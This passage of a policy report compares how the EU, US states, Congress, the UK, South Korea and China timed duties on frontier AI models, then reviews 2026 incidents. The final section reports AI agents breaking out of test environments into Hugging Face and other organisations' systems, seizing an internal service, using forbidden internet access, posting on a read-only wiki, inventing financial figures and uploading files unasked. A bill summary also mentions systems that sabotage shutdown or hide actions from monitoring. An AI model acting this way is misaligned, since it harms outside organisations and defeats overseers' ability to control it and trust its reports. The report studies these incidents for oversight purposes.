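| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 | Generally covered only if the design changes significantly |

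From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of new models had duties that nobody could enforce. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office spent the year helping providers comply, collecting information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues". The Office now has formal powers but still prefers to begin with such a dialogue.

The Commission also planned to rely during that year on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to the regulatory news service MLex. But it did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) records, so there was no panel to raise an alert for the first ten of the twelve months.

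Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that from the start of enforcement in August 2026, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". When enforcement began, she justified the new powers by saying that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

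### The longest grace for the oldest models

Article 111(3) of the Act gives models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a copy of the Commission's announcement.

The deadline depends only on when the model reached the market. xAI released Grok 4, the largest known training run of its time, on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If both companies offered their models in the EU from the first day, xAI has about two years to make Grok 4 comply, while OpenAI had no extra time for GPT-5. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could stay on sale for more than four years before the duties applied to it.

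Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Under the transition rule, every model on that list that was already on sale in the EU received extra time, so the monitoring duty did not yet bind any existing model on the day it took effect. The EU chose a threshold that covered existing models, but in practice the duty began with the next release.

The delay was short for the frontier as a whole, because companies replace their models quickly. By the summer of 2026 the leading models had been released after the cut-off. A provider that withdraws a model released before the cut-off by August 2027 will probably never have to comply with the duties for that model.

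The preamble justifies a similar concession for older high-risk systems on the grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of service. These presumably apply to models too, and are good reasons to delay some of the paperwork. For example, a provider that kept poor records of its training data in 2022 cannot go back and make better ones.

These reasons are weaker grounds for delaying monitoring. A provider can start logging incidents at any time, and an established model may have more users than a new one. Suppose the waterworks accident described earlier happened in March 2027, and the agent ran on a model that had been on sale since July 2025. The Act would not yet require the model's provider to report the accident. If the model had reached the market a month later, the provider would have two days to report it. The negotiators could have required incident reports for old models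 immediately and delayed only the documentation duties until 2027.

The exemption probably makes little practical difference to a company that sells both old and new models, because the same staff and logs can serve both. It matters more for a model such as the largest Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. Copies will stay in use whatever Meta does, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

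Providers may also disagree with the AI Office about whether an updated version counts as a new model. Wilson Sonsini advises them to decide for each model whether the transition applies and to record their reasons.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation, amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the version that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have delayed high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. It would not have changed the AI Office's powers over model providers.

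The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators stopped tying the start of these duties to standards and set fixed dates instead. Duties for high-risk uses now start 16 months later than planned, and those for high-risk products 12 months later. Companies can now plan for a known date, but if the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the EU amends the law again.

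According to the recitals, legislators postponed the high-risk duties because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, had earlier opposed a delay but stressed that both the standards and the authorities had to be in place (MLex, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*).

Neither problem delayed the duties on models. This supports the view that the delay was uneven for administrative reasons, not because concern about extreme risks took priority over protecting job applicants. It isn't proof, because recitals contain only the reasons that legislators chose to publish.

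Older high-risk systems are treated more leniently than older models, whose exemption has an end date. A recruitment system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged system for years without the new protections.

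The Omnibus set a shorter delay for its bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation entered into force. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into X over images made with Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

Virkkunen called the images "a form of gender-based violence" in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the bans took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. The regulation that postponed protection against biased hiring systems also added protection against another present harm. Such a ban is easier to apply quickly because authorities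 do not need a technical standard to recognise an app that undresses people in photographs.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Commission's statements support the earlier date. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview published on 26 August, Virkkunen said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) cites a Commission spokesman on the requests the same day.

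29 August was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the Act, which may explain the later date. Her interview rules out 29 August for the first requests. It is consistent with Mätzler's date, a Monday, but does not confirm it.

Reports also differ on how many companies received which questions. The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq give that figure for the questions about copyright and training data alone. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that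 OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Code's lead drafters had expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, and the figure of 10 falls within that range.

In the safety requests, the AI Office asked providers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use once it is available to the public. This was the first time the Office had formally demanded evidence about the monitoring duty, more than a year after the duty began for new models. Virkkunen said the Office had enclosed guidance on outside evaluation because advances in models had made them harder to assess.

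Some providers received no request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A provider that cooperates informally may therefore avoid a formal request, at least at first.

The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the power to request information from a provider. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends a request, which must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv.

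### Questions about the summer's incidents

Before the requests, two incidents had tested how far the Act applies. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

Euronews reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of the Act's limits. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

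If they are right, a model's release date matters even more. A company could have a serious accident with a finished model a week before release and owe the AI Office no report, but it would have to report the same accident within days if it happened a week later. The Code's commitment to track incidents over a model's whole life supports the opposite reading, but the Code cannot extend the Act. Although the question is unsettled, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

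The Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models, as the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* notes. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been, and which of them happened in Europe;
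- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Office needed to ask again because it had received incident reports but had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. All the companies had answered the August requests, and the Office was still analysing their replies.

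Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. The Office was apparently still gathering information in early November, three months after it gained its powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to take stronger measures if necessary, ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The letter also asked the EU to check providers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

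### How large the fines can be

A provider that breaches its duties on general-purpose models faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

The fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is limited to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, which is the source of the 7 percent maximum in some press reports. OpenAI could face this higher limit if it sold a system that broke a ban, but the lower limit applies to failing to monitor a model or report an incident.

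### Staff and outside help

Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety as a whole, a count that probably overlaps with Stan's. About 10 companies are answering safety questions, so either count gives roughly four officials per company. By comparison, The Future Society assumed that a provider would need a team of five for three months to evaluate a single model.

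Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It campaigns for stricter enforcement, so one would expect it to ask for a large number. But the November questions give some reason to think the Office needs more people, because it takes investigators as well as a form to count incidents across several companies and work out which incidents affected Europe.

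The scientific panel advises the Office, although most of its members have university jobs and serve for two years at a time. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, joined as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a secure tool for whistleblowers, which resembles the dedicated channel that the Code's chairs had recommended a year earlier. These tools may bring in evidence that providers would not volunteer, but they also give the staff more to read.

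Enforcement work will increase in the second half of 2027. The extra time for older models ends on 2 August, when the duties will apply to all those still on sale at once. The first duties for high-risk systems begin four months later. National authorities will enforce most of them, but the AI Office will be responsible when the same company has built both the system and its underlying model.

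## How the United States, the United Kingdom and Asian governments timed theirs

Outside the EU, governments that adopted duties for frontier models mostly set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The United Kingdom has promised a law but not introduced one, and China regulates AI services offered to the public without a compute threshold. In the United States, when duties apply also depends on whether Congress replaces the states' rules with a national standard.

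### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so he didn't need a vote in Congress.

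The order deferred the duty mainly by setting a threshold that no model on the market had crossed. But a company was supposed to report a large training run before it had a product to sell, so the government could have learned of the next generation of models early. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports. It had not completed that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under a year after the duty took effect.

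Three days after the revocation, Trump issued an order that treated existing federal AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The reporting duty had been a good early measure by Collingridge's standard, because a new government could undo it in a day. The drawback was that the reports stopped just as models began to cross the reporting threshold.

The Trump administration returned to oversight in 2026, mostly through testing. In early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order Trump signed in June let the government assess the national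 security risks of the most advanced systems before release, as Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

### California's veto and its second attempt

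SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, report incidents and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether people used a model in a risky setting.

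However, Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His veto therefore gives little support for delaying duties until models are stronger. Acting on his complaint about small models would bring more of today's models under a duty.

He then asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events, and advised against relying on compute alone to decide which companies to cover. It took no position on any particular bill, but warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely.

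Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Its duties began on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties from then. The law gave no general grace period for models already on sale, but a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

The veto of SB 1047 delayed California's duties by a year, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2026. The first few models crossed 10^26 FLOP during 2025, so SB 53 covered existing models from its first day, while SB 1047 would have taken effect with no known model on the market above its compute threshold.

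California has not yet published any results from its incident reporting. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so until the summary appears, outsiders cannot tell whether developers reported many incidents in 2026 or none. Even then, an aggregated count may not show which kinds of model caused the incidents.

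### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The delay let legislators amend the Act in March 2026, before anyone had to comply. It also meant that throughout 2026 the owner of a model above the threshold could be required to report an incident to California but not to New York.

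Illinois's SB 315 defers audits longer than its other requirements, until 2028. The abandoned California provision would have required them from 2030. Illinois probably delayed audits for a similar reason, since a company can write an incident report with its own staff but needs a competent outside firm for an audit. Delaying only the audits lets a state start collecting reports while the market for auditors develops.

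### Attempts to override the states

Many technology companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with federal law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

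The order had produced little by May 2026. The Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department's list of burdensome state laws was stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

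Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The governor signed the new version on 14 May. It relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and the privacy group complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Maldonado's case for keeping discrimination out of frontier laws partly depends on statutes like Colorado's, so weakening that statute leaves more discrimination that neither kind of law addresses.

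Companies' main argument for a single rulebook is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of them unrelated to frontier models. Its estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a company would save by no longer having to send incident reports to three states.

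Delay also works against people who want uniform rules. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at an event that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) covered in May. Each new state law gives companies another set of procedures to maintain and gives another legislature something to defend.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

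On 4 June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. These federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

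An expiry date makes a mistaken rule easier to correct, because Congress can let the rule lapse instead of finding the votes to repeal it. But it suits monitoring poorly, since the records become more useful the longer they run. Three years would have been long enough to set up a reporting system and collect perhaps two years of comparable data.

The state freeze drew most of the opposition. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that its wording could override all three state laws on frontier developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

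*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills because as many as eight House committees had a claim to parts of it. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. When Fiefia criticised the three-year bar in December, Keith described it as part of the "proposed Frontier AI Act", but the bar comes from the June draft.

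The July bill would bar states from regulating a narrower set of subjects: transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets and gives no time limit.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own timetable. To fall into any tier, a developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

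| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report incidents; publish information with each new model | Government must open a reporting channel within 180 days of enactment |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration | One year after enactment |
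| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation | One year after the government first licenses an organisation able to do it |

A developer that reaches one of the two upper tiers later has 90 days to comply, or until the general date if that is later. The most demanding duty on the largest companies therefore has no fixed start, and it never begins if no organisation can show the independence and skill needed for a licence. The Commission's first version of the Digital Omnibus had a similar feature, which the EU replaced with fixed dates.

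The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. It counts loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. If the waterworks agent in Sacramento had escaped its developer's control and someone had shut it down before it did any damage, the provider would have had to report the escape to the federal government but not to California.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Congress would have to amend the law to cover efficient models below 10^26 operations.

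If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the reporting channel might not open until 28 December, and large developers would have until 1 July 2028 to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary's first report to Congress on incidents would be due on 1 January 2028, possibly only four days after the channel opened, so the sponsors evidently hoped for an earlier vote.

The bar on state rules could create a gap in reporting. The sponsors' summary gives no separate start date for the bar. If it applied from enactment and covered existing laws, developers might stop reporting to California up to six months before there was a federal body to report to. Congress could avoid this by keeping state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

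### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to have the means to slow, suspend or shut down a system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Companies would also have to report serious failures and unexpected behaviour, according to Eastern Eye.

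The bill sets its compute threshold in dollars. It covers a system that would cost more than $100 million to develop at prevailing cloud-computing prices, if the company also offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill could therefore cover today's leading commercial models, not just a future generation. But as with the cost test in SB 1047, some models may drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper.

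The sales requirement leaves a more immediate gap. A model that has no sales because it is unreleased would apparently fall outside the definition, even though an agent can escape during testing. OpenAI's July incident, which prompted the bill, involved an unreleased model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. It could also act if unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are much higher, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

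The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security's power under the other bill would overlap with it, so Congress would have to choose one department or write an exception before passing both bills.

### The end-of-year session and the new Congress

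In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) had recorded only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members of both parties were more willing to regulate, but did not expect a quick result.

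By 2 December Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The lame-duck session, between the election and January, had concentrated on exports of AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that members wanted to add new restrictions to the annual defence bill after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

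The election made federal preemption of strict state laws less likely, because Trahan's party will control both chambers and she now wants federal law to set a minimum. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, with wider incident reporting than in the July bill. But under a federal minimum, it can be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the federal one, and California's 15-day deadline is weaker. If a state counted discrimination as an incident, its law would cover a harm that the federal bill does not, and a court might have to decide whether that made the law stricter or merely different.

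Democrats will have at least 259 House members and 56 of the 100 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and bring a bill to a vote. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has asked for a minimally burdensome national standard, which a federal law that left stricter state rules in place would not provide. Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

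In the meantime, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to find out what happened in any malfunction or breach. This could be useful, but companies would not have to answer.

### The United Kingdom

The British government chose to learn about the risks before it legislated. Its white paper of March 2023 gave existing regulators five principles to apply and proposed no new duties for AI developers. In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also announced the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test advanced models and study their dangers.

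In February 2024 the UK government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured. It also made a case for future binding requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It gave no date for legislating and no test for when the risks were understood well enough.

The United Kingdom did more than delay. Its institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested leading companies' models before release, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart. This was close to a government pilot, and it built expertise in evaluation at limited cost. But companies gave access voluntarily, so the United Kingdom gained no legal right to incident reports.

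Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. No bill followed. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. If so, the reason for waiting had changed from a lack of evidence to concern about foreign policy and investment.

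The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's proposal goes well beyond frontier models and would cover present harms to people's rights, which may make it harder to pass quickly. A short law on incident reporting would be easier to draft, and the AI Security Institute already has staff who could read the reports.

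### South Korea

South Korea deferred its AI duties in three ways. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, but its duties did not take effect until 22 January 2026. A government decree set the compute threshold for the Act's safety duty at 10^26 FLOP. The Ministry of Science and ICT also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

The safety duty broadly resembles the EU's. A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the ministry. In January 2026 this probably applied to no Korean models and at most a few foreign ones. Korean companies that hope to catch up with OpenAI therefore have a clear rule but no immediate compliance costs.

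Other parts of the Act apply to weaker systems. For example, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and operators of AI in areas such as medical care and lending have extra duties. Korea placed duties on present uses but reserved the frontier duty for the largest models, much as the EU originally planned.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU's is several hundred times larger. A company that neglects the safety duty can be fined only after ignoring an order to comply. A global company may therefore care less about the grace period than about the publicity from a government order. The grace period does give the ministry time to explain the rules to smaller firms, which was its stated purpose.

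### China

China first regulated services that people were already using. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. The government had published the first draft of these measures in April, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

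The Interim Measures have no compute threshold. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size. Providers must prevent discrimination, protect personal information and keep out content the state prohibits. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

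China's rules include a form of monitoring. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must act against the user, keep records and report that too. China required providers to watch for misuse two years before the EU's duties on models began. But providers must also watch for political speech, so starting a duty early does not prove that it protects the public.

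The Measures do not apply to companies that develop models only for research or internal use, an activity that frontier laws elsewhere try to cover. The Measures would not require such a company to report a dangerous laboratory accident, although general cybersecurity laws might apply.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers extreme risks, including loss of human control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it is guidance and creates no legal duty. An amendment to the country's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not define a frontier model or require its developer to report.

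China regulated present harms immediately but deferred regulating frontier risks, which it left to guidance and general law. California made the opposite choice in SB 53.

### The dates compared

Authorities in California and China could act on a breach from the day the duty began. Providers in the EU had a year without fines, and companies in South Korea have at least a year.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Models covered at adoption | Start date | Enforcement date |
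|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, including models on sale | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| US: 2023 executive order | Above 10^26; none on sale | January 2024 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US: FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26, including models on sale | In stages after enactment | None unless Congress passes it |
| California: SB 53 | Above 10^26; a handful | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
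| New York: RAISE Act | Above 10^26; a handful | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier models | 2028 for audits | 2028 for audits |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, set later by decree; probably no Korean model | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest for fines |
| China: Interim Measures | Public generative AI services of any size | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

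## What the incidents of 2026 show about monitoring

During 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the known cases happened while the companies were training or testing the models. In September, Google confirmed an incident of its own from May. Some monitoring duties were already in force. California's reporting law had applied since January, and the EU's rules had covered new models since August 2025, although the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The incidents are therefore an early test of whether duties on current models were needed and whether they worked.

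### How long disclosure took

A company can be slow to disclose what its model has done because it does not know, or because it knows and tells nobody. The table separates the two delays as far as the dates allow.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Disclosure | Days from incident to disclosure | Days from knowledge to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | To the public, 21 July | 10 | 1 |
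| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | To the Australian government, 10 September | 84 | 10 to 40 |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Apparently late July | To the public, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Probably 9 at most |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May | September at the latest | To the public, September | About 90 to 150 | Cannot be calculated |
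| Google's incident | May | September at the latest | To the public, September | About 90 to 150 | Cannot be calculated |
| Six smaller OpenAI cases | From October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August | To the public, 16 September | Up to about 11 months | 38 to 114 |

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the break-in before the two companies shared information. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public a day later, so nearly all of the delay in disclosure came from OpenAI not knowing that its agents were involved.

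Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the incidents in its tracker of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI did not know about the case for at least 44 of the 84 days, and then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. Even 10 days is twice the five that the EU's Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. However, neither the Code nor SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because reports under the Code go to European authorities and reports under SB 53 go to California's.

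Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, at least 91 days before Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

In the German case, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki that they had permission only to read. The six smaller cases came from training and testing. For example, one model invented financial figures, and another uploaded a file to the internet without asking. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists 25 May, 9 July and 9 August as dates when OpenAI discovered them. OpenAI told the public about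 those cases between 38 and 114 days after discovering them.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before its agents reached Hugging Face. Its technical report gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.
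- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down the same day.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

The break-in began four days later, 46 days after the first of these observations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. According to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

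A duty to collect evidence would not have prevented this on its own, because OpenAI already had the evidence. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The Code's division of responsibilities, with a risk executive who does not run research, is meant to address this kind of failure. That executive might have stopped the tests on 27 June, but might also have accepted the on-call team's advice.

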